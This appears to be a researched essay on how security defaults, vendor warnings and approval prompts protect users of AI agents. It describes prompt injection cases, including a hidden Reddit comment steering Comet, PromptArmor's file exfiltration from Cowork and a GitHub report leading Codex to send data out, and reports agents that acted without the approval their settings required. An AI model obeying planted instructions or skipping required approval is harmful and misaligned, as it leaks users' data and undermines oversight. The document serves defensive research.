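Macros are small programs inside Office documents, and criminals used them for years to install malware from email attachments. Office ran them only if the user clicked a button in a warning bar, and attackers used the text of the document to persuade people to click it. Organisations could block macros in files from the internet altogether, but Sophos' *Office macro security* noted that this setting was off by default and awkward for small businesses and home users to turn on.

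In February 2022 Microsoft announced that it would block macros from the internet by default in Office. The new message bar has no button to enable them. Users have to open the file's properties and tick "Unblock", according to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*. The change therefore mainly made the default harder to override, rather than changing whether macros started on or off.

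Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reported that attackers' use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. The email security company attributed the fall to Microsoft's announcements. But the block only began reaching Office's main release channel on 27 July 2022, and some business customers did not get it until January 2023, so most of the measured fall came before most users had the protection. Attackers may have changed their methods in anticipation, or for other reasons. Microsoft had also announced a separate block on an older kind of Excel macro in October 2021. Proofpoint cautioned that one large criminal group could noticeably affect its data.

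Later figures are easier to connect with the block itself. IBM found 93% less spam carrying documents with the main type of macro in 2023 than in 2022, and almost none after late March 2023.

However, both companies counted attackers' methods, not victims. While macro attachments declined in Proofpoint's data, campaigns using shortcuts and container files, such as disk images and compressed archives, rose by nearly 175%. Office decides what to block using a hidden mark that Windows attaches to files from the internet. An attacker could put a document inside a container so that only the container received the mark. The container could also hold a malicious program instead of a macro.

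Cybersecurity Dive reported that by early 2023 attackers were also hiding scripts in files for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* found that no single technique had replaced macros and that criminals kept testing new ones and copying one another. The default took away a dependable method and probably slowed attackers down, but we can't infer that the number of people infected fell by two-thirds.

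Blocking macros also caused problems for people who used them in their work. Microsoft briefly reversed the change after complaints and then resumed it. A customer whose business builds Excel reports commented on Microsoft's announcement that clients complained about the block every day.

### Security defaults: who left them on

In 2022 Microsoft began extending its security defaults to existing organisations, and more than 94% of those that received them kept them. But Microsoft had chosen organisations that were likely to accept the defaults, starting with those that had no custom sign-in policies and didn't use older sign-in methods that the defaults would have blocked. Its documentation also excludes customers with premium licences from the automatic change. The 94% figure is therefore weak evidence of what a large company with complicated systems would do.

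In 2023 Microsoft said that organisations with security defaults had 80% fewer compromises than those without. A year earlier Weinert had also given a figure of 80%, but relative to all organisations, including those with the defaults. Organisations with and without the defaults also differed in other ways. Some of those without them still used older, weaker sign-in methods, which would exaggerate the benefit of the defaults. Others had stricter policies of their own, which would hide some of the benefit.

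The evidence for multifactor authentication itself is better. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, used data from April to September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample of suspicious business accounts by hand, and the researchers scaled up the results to the whole population. They estimated that attackers had compromised 1.0071% of accounts without multifactor authentication and 0.0079% of those with it, a reduction of 99.22%. All the researchers worked at Microsoft. Some of the difference may also have other causes, because organisations that use multifactor authentication may be more careful in other ways.

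If everyone faces the same risk, a protection this effective prevents fewer than 2% of account takeovers when 1.8% of people use it, and about 79% when 80% do. A vendor whose optional protection has few users would therefore gain much more by turning it on by default than by making it slightly stronger.

*Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* notes that attackers can get around the second check by phishing or by taking over a session after the user has signed in. A default works best against untargeted attacks. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts in which login checks stopped every automated attack, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks.

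### What carries over to AI agents

Most people never open a macro from the internet, and multifactor authentication leaves an account's functions intact after sign-in. But someone who buys an agent to answer email wants it to send email. If sending is off by default, many buyers will enable it on the first day. If 60% do (another invented figure), 600,000 of a million customers are exposed despite the safer default, compared with 100,000 in the earlier table.

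Default settings probably change the outcome most for capabilities that few buyers care about, such as loading images from unknown websites. For capabilities people are paying for, a vendor can still start with narrower permissions. An email agent that can at first write only to the user's colleagues is useful on the first day, and some users will never need to let it write to anyone else.

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is optional, so its effect depends on who turns it on. If people adopted it as rarely as they once adopted optional multifactor authentication, fewer than 2 in 100 would use it. OpenAI designed the mode for a small group at high risk, so even that rate might be enough if the people who turned it on were in that group. The share of the group using the mode is a more useful figure than total uptake, which would not show who the users were.

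In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents, then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 20.6% said they approve agents' requests by default, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 22.4% said they refuse to give blanket permission. Some interviewees gave blanket permission but kept passwords or sensitive code off-limits, and one sometimes bypassed the permission system.

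The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and social media, and participants may not have described their habits accurately. Developers also know more about software risks than most users of an office assistant. The survey suggests that some users loosen a cautious default over time, but it doesn't measure how many customers run an agent with its restrictions off. Vendors are best placed to count those customers, as Microsoft did with multifactor authentication.

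Giving users more settings may not help much. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Those who could write standing rules in advance mostly chose "ask", which put off the decision until the agent was working. Their rules blocked less of the agent's overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to an AI model did. A vendor that replaces a carefully chosen default with a page of options could therefore leave people worse protected.

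### When a default loosens

AutoRun and Office macros became more restricted over time. AI features can become less restricted, as with Anthropic's browser agent, which was initially off by default for Enterprise customers but was on by default by October 2026.

Switching a feature from off to on by default exposes users who had been protected because they never changed the setting. Suppose that 5% of users had the feature on before the switch and 90% have it on afterward. Eighteen times as many users are now exposed, so the risk to each of them would have to fall to an eighteenth of its old level to keep the expected number of hijackings the same.

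Anthropic could argue that the risk has fallen by more than that, because the attack success rate in its browser tests, with added safeguards, fell from 11.2% to zero. But the tests differed, and the second result has an upper limit of about 2.3%, which is about a fifth of the first.

Notice gives customers a chance to object. When Microsoft introduced stricter sign-in policies in 2023, it gave organisations 90 days to review them, during which the policies recorded what they would have blocked without blocking anything. When it extended Copilot's connectors to more users in April 2026, it gave administrators seven days. The stricter policies could lock people out of their work, which justified a long trial, but a new connection to outside data should also get more than a week's review.

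Exceptions can outlast the reason for them. The organisations mentioned earlier still had AutoRun on in 2022, and Office still runs macros in documents that a user had approved before that year's change, unless a policy blocks them. An administrator who opens a connector for a three-month trial could leave the same kind of gap by forgetting to close it. Administrators can also guard against a later change in the default by recording a deliberate "off" wherever the product allows it, even for a feature that is already off, since Anthropic's change preserved only the choices that owners had made.

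## What do warnings tell users, and what do they ask of them?

A warning, unlike a cautious default, works only if people act on it, so its value depends on what they have to do and whether they can do it.

A useful warning for the owner of an assistant that reads and sends mail would explain that a stranger's email can contain instructions the assistant may obey. It would describe the possible harm, such as private messages going to that stranger, and a way to avoid it, such as leaving the mailbox disconnected. It would also appear while the owner can still do so, ideally just before connecting the mailbox. People who read only that a feature carries "security risks" don't know what to avoid, and good advice on a help page comes too late for those who find it after a theft.

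### How the products compare

The table compares the warnings for four products by the harm described, the action expected of users and the timing. It draws on OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025), Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* and *Use Claude Cowork safely*, and Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025). All three vendors describe the hazard similarly, as hidden or planted text that can redirect the agent.

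| Product | Harm the vendor names | What it asks users to do | Where users find the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, October 2025 | Data stolen from logged-in sites; actions the user didn't intend | Use the agent logged out; monitor what it does | The browser's prompt for agent mode; the launch post |
| Claude in Chrome, late 2026 | Stolen data, such as bank statements | Start with trusted sites; use a browser profile without sensitive accounts; stop the agent if it behaves oddly | Help page |
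| Claude Cowork, late 2026 | Unwanted actions, such as a $1,000 transfer | Keep sensitive files away from it; give it only trusted sites; monitor it for suspicious actions | Help page; a shorter version in the January launch announcement |
| Windows 11's experimental agent features, December 2025 | Stolen data; installed malware | Read the information and understand the security implications | Support page; Windows also shows a dialog when someone selects the setting |

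Atlas's warning was the best timed, because users saw it when they were deciding whether to use the agent. Axios reported that the prompt for agent mode warned of "always some risk" that attackers could break OpenAI's safeguards and reach users' data or act as them on sites where they were logged in.

Anthropic gives the most detailed advice, but a user has to go to a help page for most of it. The Cowork page has ten numbered pieces of advice, up from five in a February 2026 copy of *Using Cowork safely*. The list grew along with the product, which can now run scheduled tasks and operate other programs on the user's screen. The longer version is more accurate, but fewer people will remember all of it while they work.

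Perplexity's help pages for Comet focus more on the agent asking permission. In *Comet for Enterprise*, Perplexity promises that the agent "always checks with you" before important or sensitive actions. After an update in November 2025, Comet was supposed to pause before logging in to an account or making a purchase, according to The Hans India's *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety*. Morales explains in *Managing Comet Assistant permissions* that a business's administrators can decide whether its members may choose "Always Allow" and skip these requests.

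But the reviewers who covered Perplexity's Comet for the AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted survey of AI agents, never saw it stop for approval. They may not have given it a task that Perplexity counts as sensitive. Users would have the same difficulty, because a promise to ask before "important" actions is useful only if they know which actions the vendor considers important.

### OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" labels

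In February 2026 OpenAI introduced a standard label, "Elevated Risk", for a short list of existing features in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex. These features connect to a network in ways that create risks, and OpenAI believes the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address them. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* says the most common of these risks is prompt injection. The label is an exclamation mark inside a shield, and it usually comes with guidance on the feature.

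OpenAI's example is network access for Codex, which is off in cloud tasks until a developer turns it on. The settings screen shows the label and explains what changes, what could go wrong and when the access is appropriate. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists the risks as prompt injection, stolen code or passwords, malware and licensing problems. It advises developers to allow only the domains they need and to review the agent's work log.

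Willison recorded nearly identical wording for this advice on the settings screen in June 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced the "Elevated Risk" label. The label made existing warnings more consistent and easier to recognise, but it didn't change what Codex could do.

The Codex warning is still one of the better ones, because the controls users need to act on it are on the same screen. In OpenAI's example, a developer asks Codex to fix a problem reported on GitHub. The report contains a command that sends the description of the latest code change to an attacker's server, and Codex runs it. Limiting Codex to the preset list of 71 common domains would have stopped this leak, because the attacker's server isn't on the list. So would allowing Codex to fetch pages but not submit data. GitHub is on the list, however, so the hostile report would still reach Codex.

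In its February announcement, OpenAI promised that it "will remove" a label once security advances have reduced the risk enough for general use, but the help page says only that OpenAI "may" do so. OpenAI gives no threshold, such as a maximum attack success rate, so outsiders can't check whether a label has been removed too early. Leaving a label on too long is also a problem, because people who see a warning on a feature that never harms them have reason to ignore the next one.

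The label also doesn't show how large the risk is. Anthropic's help page for Claude in Chrome at least gives a test result, an attack success rate below 0.08% with Opus 4.8, but that rate isn't a user's own chance of being hijacked.

According to the help page, the standard "representations and warranties" (contractual assurances) for OpenAI's generally available services do not cover labelled features. The page says users should turn these features on only if they understand the additional risks and are comfortable with them. The shield therefore means that different terms apply, as well as warning of a technical hazard, but few people would guess this from looking at it.

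### The notice on Windows 11

In October 2025 Microsoft announced Copilot Actions for Windows 11, an agent that can click, type and scroll in a person's programs and work on local files. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes it as an experimental feature for Windows Insiders, people who volunteer to test early versions of Windows. Microsoft began releasing it to them gradually in November.

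The agent needs a setting called "Experimental agentic features", which is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and this turns it on for everyone who uses the computer. Windows can then create a separate account and workspace for each agent, where the agent works while the person does something else. The separation limits what the agent can see of the person's desktop.

With the setting on, the agent can still reach useful and private material, because it can request access to six folders (Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos). In the first preview versions, users who wanted to keep an agent out of these folders had to turn the whole setting off. By December, newer versions prompted users for consent and let them choose "Allow always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" for each agent, but each choice covered all six folders.

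Microsoft is unusually direct in warning on its support page that malicious content in a document or on the screen can override an agent's instructions and lead to "data exfiltration or malware installation". It recommends that people read the page and understand the security implications of enabling an agent.

The weak part of the warning is the instruction to "understand the security implications," which leaves users with a decision but no guidance on how to make it. A home user can't inspect the barrier around the agent's workspace or estimate how often the model would follow instructions planted in a document. Microsoft knows far more about both, so a critic can fairly ask why the user should have to judge whether the feature is safe enough.

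In a company, requiring an administrator to turn the feature on often involves an expert, but at home the administrator is usually whoever set up the computer. If Alice turns the feature on for a family laptop, it is also on for Ben, who never had to visit the setting or read the notice. Ben may later get a request to share a folder, but that request covers much less than Alice's decision to turn the feature on.

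Microsoft's blunt notice is reasonable for a preview. Insiders have chosen to try unfinished software, the feature is off by default, and Microsoft promised more detailed controls before a general release. The same notice would be much weaker protection for ordinary customers who received the agent with a new computer.

### Advice that people can follow before they start

Some of the vendors' advice is practical because users can follow it once, before the agent starts, without having to recognise an attack. In Atlas's logged-out mode, for example, the agent ignored the browser's existing cookies, the small files that keep people signed in to websites, and did not log in to any account without specific approval, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*. A hijacked agent would therefore have had much less to steal.

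Anthropic's suggestion of a separate browser profile works similarly. A profile has its own logins, so a person can create one for Claude and never sign in to a bank there. For Cowork, Anthropic suggests a dedicated working folder and backups of important files. These steps take some effort, but they don't require knowing how language models fail.

The warnings ask for precautions that conflict with what the products are for. At Atlas's launch, OpenAI showed the agent filling an Instacart basket after a request for "the usual beach-day stuff", a task that gets much harder without the user's account and past orders. Security Boulevard reported that PromptArmor, which found the way around Cowork's list of permitted domains, pointed out that Anthropic told people to keep sensitive files away from Cowork while encouraging them to use it to organise their desktops.

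The list of things to avoid with Claude in Chrome is even harder to reconcile with ordinary use. Anthropic strongly advises against using it to manage or act on sensitive information, such as financial accounts, legal documents, health information, work accounts with sensitive company data and sites containing other people's personal information. Taken literally, the last example rules out nearly every mailbox and social network. A user who wants help with email has to decide which part of the warning to disregard, and there is little guidance on the page for doing so.

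For people who did need to log in, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommended "well-scoped actions on very trusted sites", such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*). A vague request to review all one's email and take whatever action is needed would be riskier.

Anyone can make a request more specific, which probably reduces the amount of unfamiliar text the agent reads. But this offers limited protection, since the resignation letter in OpenAI's demonstration followed a narrow request for an out-of-office reply.

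### "Use trusted sites"

People usually trust a site because they trust the company that runs it. To judge the risk of prompt injection, they need to know who can write on the page, and they can't learn that from a familiar company name.

Brave's *Agentic Browser Security* demonstrated a prompt injection attack with a Reddit post. A comment on the post contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a person clicks it. When the user asked Comet to summarise the page, the assistant read the hidden comment and began looking up the user's account details. Reddit itself was not malicious, and a careful user who checked the page first might have seen nothing wrong.

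Anthropic advises users of Claude in Chrome to avoid sites with "user-generated content from unknown sources". This is more accurate than advising them to use only "trusted sites", but it rules out much more of the web, including shops that publish customer reviews and newspapers that publish readers' comments.

Cowork's help page uses the broader idea of a "trust boundary" around sources that a person considers safe and controls, such as personal files and company communications. Even these can contain a stranger's words. A downloaded document, for example, becomes one of the user's personal files once it is saved, whoever wrote it. In PromptArmor's attack on Cowork, the victim supplied the poisoned file, presumably without knowing what was in it.

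It would be better to ask users whether an outsider could have written any part of what the agent is about to read. Most people could answer that for a Reddit thread or an inbox, but the answer would be "yes" for most of the tasks that make an agent worth having.

### "Watch for suspicious actions"

When Cowork launched in January 2026, Anthropic told people to monitor Claude for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison (2026) objected in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* that it was unfair to ask this of "regular non-programmer users". PromptArmor made the same criticism, noting that Cowork was meant for people without technical training. The warning was still on Anthropic's help page in late 2026.

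PromptArmor's attack shows how much a user would need to know to follow the advice. Claude uploaded the file with curl, a program that sends web requests from a command line, and many office workers wouldn't recognise the command. A user who did might see that the file was going to Anthropic and assume it was safe. To spot the theft, the user would have needed to notice that the access key in the command belonged to another account.

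Users also have a lot to watch. When Willison asked Cowork which blog drafts were closest to being ready, it searched the web 44 times to check which had already been published. All the searches were legitimate, but a person checking for data theft would have had to read each one to make sure it contained no private text from the drafts.

Anthropic has since made its guidance more realistic. It now tells users that they "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command" and suggests looking for broader signs that a non-programmer can understand, such as Claude opening files or websites the user hadn't mentioned. But an agent often has good reasons to open a page its user didn't name, so these signs will produce false alarms, and a leak through an expected website will produce no sign.

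Vendors have also tried to make users watch what the agent does. OpenAI's Watch Mode was supposed to pause Atlas on certain sensitive sites if the user moved away from the tab. Willison tried it on GitHub and an online banking site the day after launch, and on both sites Atlas continued after he switched to another application. GitHub may not have been on OpenAI's list of sensitive sites, but OpenAI had named financial institutions as an example. One person's quick test of a new product doesn't establish how often Watch Mode failed, but it does show that users couldn't safely assume it was on.

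Even when such a mode works, the software can check only that the right tab is open, not that the user is paying attention or understands what the agent is doing. ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* describes a related aid in Comet, a side panel that shows where the agent clicks and scrolls. The panel gives an attentive user better information but doesn't show which click an attacker caused.

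Watching an agent work can prevent some harm. A user who saw it address a resignation letter to the chief executive would know at once that something was wrong, and could stop the agent if it worked slowly enough. The advice to watch works best against visible, surprising actions and worst against theft that the user is unlikely to notice.

It also removes much of the benefit of having an agent. Microsoft promotes the Windows workspace as a place where agents work in the background while people keep using their computers. Cowork's scheduled tasks can run when the user's computer is off, and Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can monitor them in real time. It advises people to keep sensitive data out of such tasks, which can prevent a theft, and to review the results afterwards, which can only help them discover one.

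Anthropic has moved some of the checking from people to software. In the August 2025 pilot of its browser extension, Willison reported, Claude asked by default before publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data. By late 2026 the extension's Cowork side panel started in "Automatically approve" mode, in which Claude screens its own actions and stops only when something needs the user's approval. People who want to review every action have to switch to "Manually approve". Users have less to do in the automatic mode, and it may well protect them better if the screening is as good as Anthropic's tests suggest. But unless they change the setting, the advice to review Claude's proposed actions now applies to fewer of them.

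### The case for warning people anyway

Vendors have a good argument for giving these warnings early, since they know their agents can be hijacked and saying so is better than letting customers find out from an attacker. Willison, a persistent critic of browser agents, credited Anthropic with honesty about Cowork and noted that most of its Chrome pilot announcement was about security risks. Anthropic had published an attack success rate that made its product look bad.

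Another argument is that people should be free to accept a risk. OpenAI believes some users may be comfortable with the dangers of labelled features and should be able to decide for themselves. The argument is persuasive in the case of a developer who gives Codex internet access in a test project with no secrets, because the developer understands the setting, can restrict it and will bear most of the loss if something goes wrong.

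The argument that warned users have accepted the risk is less persuasive when they don't know what they are exposing. In *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025), George Chalhoub of University College London discussed how easily users of AI browsers can import their passwords and browsing history from Chrome, and said they were "not really opting in knowingly". A user also cannot accept the risk for colleagues whose messages are in the user's mailbox, because those colleagues never saw the warning.

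The vendors can also reply that they don't rely on warnings alone. Atlas's agent couldn't run code in the browser, download files or reach other programs on the computer. Microsoft gives Windows agents their own accounts, and Anthropic scans incoming content and requires permission before Cowork permanently deletes a file. Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack Comet. In Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the work had helped the company find and close gaps before launch.

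With these protections in place, a warning has to cover only the attacks that get past them and the cases where they don't apply. Cowork's deletion check, for example, doesn't apply when Claude operates programs on the user's screen, and the automatic screening generally skips connector tools that the user has set to "Always allow". Someone who has read only that Cowork asks before deleting files could reasonably think they were safer than they are.

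None of this answers Willison's main complaint that vendors are handing security decisions to people who can't make them well. Willison called this an "unfair burden" when Atlas launched, and wrote in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that the browser's main defence seemed to be a user who watched it constantly. Stuckey described several other defences in a more detailed account the next day, so Willison's first impression was too harsh. But the complaint about logged-in mode still stood, because the user had to decide which sites and tasks were safe.

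Stuckey compared prompt injection to computer viruses in the early 2000s and said it was important for everyone to learn responsible use. Willison doubted that the average computer user had ever really learned to avoid viruses. He thought efforts to stop them had been much more successful on phones, where the operating system tightly restricts what software can do.

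## Do warnings and approval prompts protect people?

In a large 2013 field study of browser warnings about dangerous pages, Akhawe and Felt found that people's responses depended heavily on the warnings' design. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites that result alongside two less encouraging ones. Few Android users paid attention to, or understood, the permission screen shown when they installed an app, and people tended to accept a consent dialog without much thought if it looked like others they knew. People pay less attention to a notice as it repeats, an effect called habituation.

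AI products rely on users to pay attention to warnings and to approval prompts, which pause the agent until the user allows a particular action, such as sending an email. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 agent systems they examined. These prompts seem to protect people much better than warnings because a refusal can stop an attack even after the model has started following the injected instructions, but the user has to recognise the bad request among all the ordinary ones.

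### What people notice when an agent turns on them

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recruited 303 people online. Each person used an AI assistant for three of nine tasks that the researchers had built and sabotaged. In one task, a hidden note in a CV distorted the assistant's ranking of job candidates. In another, a malicious email made the assistant reply with private information and then delete the evidence. The researchers did not tell participants the purpose of the study, and asked them at the end whether they had noticed anything unusual.

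Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning.

| Warning | How it appeared | Noticed something unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Once, at the start | 8.6% |
| Constant reminder | An icon and a short warning beside every answer | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | A dialog that stopped the work when the output looked suspicious | 25.0% |

The paper's headline figure of 8.6% therefore describes people who were shown only a general disclaimer at the start, much like those on vendors' help pages. Only 24% of people noticed it. The figures in the table are also inflated because they include people who answered "unsure". The share who could correctly describe what had gone wrong was 2.7% with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the alert.

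The experiment had no group without a warning, so it can't show whether the disclaimer helped. The paper also gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, either about 100 people in each group or 183, 60 and 60, which makes it hard to judge how precise the results are. The percentages probably count attacks rather than people, since elsewhere Li and colleagues say that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed an attack.

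The alert appeared just when the assistant's output was suspicious, an advantage that alerts in a real product might lack. A vendor would need a good detector to time alerts that well, and could use a good enough one to block the action instead.

The alert helped less when the output was harder to check. In the web search task, people noticed 50% of attacks with the alert and 9.8% with the disclaimer. In the email task, which is closest to the attacks on real assistants, the alert raised the share only from 9.3% to 15%. A person can check a search result quickly. To find a leak in a mailbox, they have to work out what the assistant sent, to whom, and whether it should have, and a general warning to be careful doesn't make that easier.

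Warnings could also increase people's trust in a compromised assistant. Participants who missed the attack often trusted the assistant more afterwards, especially if they had seen the reminder or the alert. One IT professional who had missed an attack wrote that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". This is understandable, since a product that warns about danger appears to check for it. A vendor's warning can therefore leave some customers less careful than they would have been without it.

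Confidence and expertise didn't help much either. Before the tasks, 75.3% of participants felt confident that they could spot problems with AI, but they noticed no more attacks than the others. People with advanced technical expertise noticed slightly fewer attacks than everyone else under all three warnings. The differences are too small to show that expertise makes people worse at noticing attacks, but they give a company no reason to think its technical staff are safe.

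### How a harmless step completes a forbidden task

Even a person who reads every approval prompt carefully can approve an attack, because the prompt may leave out the information needed to recognize it. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". A planted instruction in one supplier's note causes the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

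The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file's name is ordinary. The request is still forbidden because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier. A check on the destination would miss this too, as one did when Claude Cowork uploaded files to an approved domain.

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval prompt designs on 80 volunteers, 20 for each design. Each volunteer answered 12 requests, half of them unsafe, which made 960 decisions.

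| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action, with its details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

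In the invoice case, the last design quoted the user's instruction and showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. The user had to decide whether sending it would break the instruction.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, however it was arranged. Whether showing the combined consequence works better than showing the full log is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals with the combined consequence, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When an unsafe request depended on a chain of several earlier steps, the two designs did equally badly, with 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 each.

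The better prompts took people about twice as long as the short description, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. That is a difference of only 7 requests out of 120, so chance could explain it. If the drop is real, it would matter a great deal in ordinary use, where attacks are rare. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is unsafe (an invented figure) and that people approve requests at the rates in the table. In 100,000 requests, replacing the short description with the combined consequence would stop about 31 more unsafe actions and block about 5,800 more legitimate ones, or roughly 190 legitimate requests refused for each extra attack stopped.

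In practice, people wouldn't keep refusing at those rates. After several hundred harmless requests, most would expect the next one to be harmless too, and would probably approve more requests, including attacks. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when unsafe requests are rare, but their experiment couldn't measure it because half the requests were unsafe.

Software could use the same information to block requests without asking anyone. The researchers' program tracked which data had gone into each file, and in a separate test they let it block requests that broke the user's instruction or that it couldn't assess. Blocking reduced the number of attacks that led to unsafe actions from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one small open model as the agent, and from 58 to 7 with another. Each agent completed 4 fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. The tests differ too much to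 compare these results exactly with the volunteers' results. The program also had a complete record of the agent's actions, and when the researchers hid part of that record, the agent completed only 76.7% of its legitimate tasks.

### Attention after fifty prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a larger experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

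Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when they met it early in a session, and about 5% of the time after they had answered 50 or more prompts. This drop is the most direct evidence of habituation to an agent's prompts, although testers who got through 50 prompts in a session may have been clicking through them quickly from the start. It is just as worrying that most testers approved the command early in a session, before repetition had much time to affect them.

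The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad could happen. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace these prompts with an automated reviewer. Both are reasons to doubt the exact figure, but they probably can't explain such a low refusal rate.

Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the least informative prompt. Six of the twelve requests they saw were unsafe, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one unsafe request in a whole session. The two studies differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that experiments with many attacks overestimate how often people will refuse unsafe requests in ordinary work.

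### What people do in their own work

Participants in these experiments had little of their own to lose. Records from actual use don't have that problem, but nobody knows how many of the requests people approved were dangerous.

Until mid-August 2026, Claude Code by default asked every user for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and in August the company put the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed. Their reasons were presumably mostly unrelated to security, but the rejections show that users will say no when asked about something they care about and can judge.

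By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered general-purpose tools such as Python, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed altogether. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, citing other Anthropic research, reports that new users let the agent approve everything in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users may have learned which projects are safe to leave unsupervised, but prompts no longer protect them in those sessions.

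Code review is a slower, more deliberate kind of approval. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed code changes written by AI agents on GitHub during 2025, and compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on individual lines of code fell by 22% between reviewers' first and latest reviews. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

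Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the best explanation, partly because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would also earn more approvals and need fewer comments, and the agents received updates in 2025. Because the study didn't measure the code's quality, it can't show whether reviewers had good reason to trust the code more or were paying less attention. The study also looked at code quality in general, and a reviewer who overlooks clumsy code might still spot a stolen password.

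In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of developers said they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% said they skim them. Most said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%) and at requests they didn't expect (63.6%). An attacker can get around the second habit by wording a planted instruction as a routine step, which is also what made Rahman and Kim's attacks work. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

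*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents that had deleted, overwritten or leaked files, or that had flaws that would let them do so. Missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action (some reports involved both). Only 21 of the 290 involved prompt injection, so most of the evidence is about agents' own mistakes. The reports also can't show how often approval prevents harm, because few people would post about a disaster that a prompt had averted.

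### When agents don't ask

Some agents act without asking even when their settings suggest they will ask. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in chat and agent modes. Users generally had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could not inspect or control.

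The researchers set a mail tool in Claude to "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. An administrator who picks that setting presumably expects a person to approve each action, although a draft is fairly harmless and the researchers had more or less asked for this one. The only way they found to turn off the automatic decision was to block the tool.

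Michael and Roesner couldn't set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, and the agent opened Gmail there without the approval that ChatGPT required elsewhere. In Cowork, they couldn't revoke a session's access to a folder after granting it, and reopening an old session restored that access. They tested a few tasks in products that change often, so some of this may no longer be true. Their results still give administrators a reason to test what a setting does before relying on it.

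### Fewer prompts and better ones

If people stop reading prompts because there are too many, a vendor can make most of them unnecessary with a sandbox, which confines an agent to certain files and network addresses and lets it work within those limits without asking. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox for Claude Code that cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped. The protection comes from the sandbox's deterministic limits, and people may give the remaining prompts more attention because there are fewer of them.

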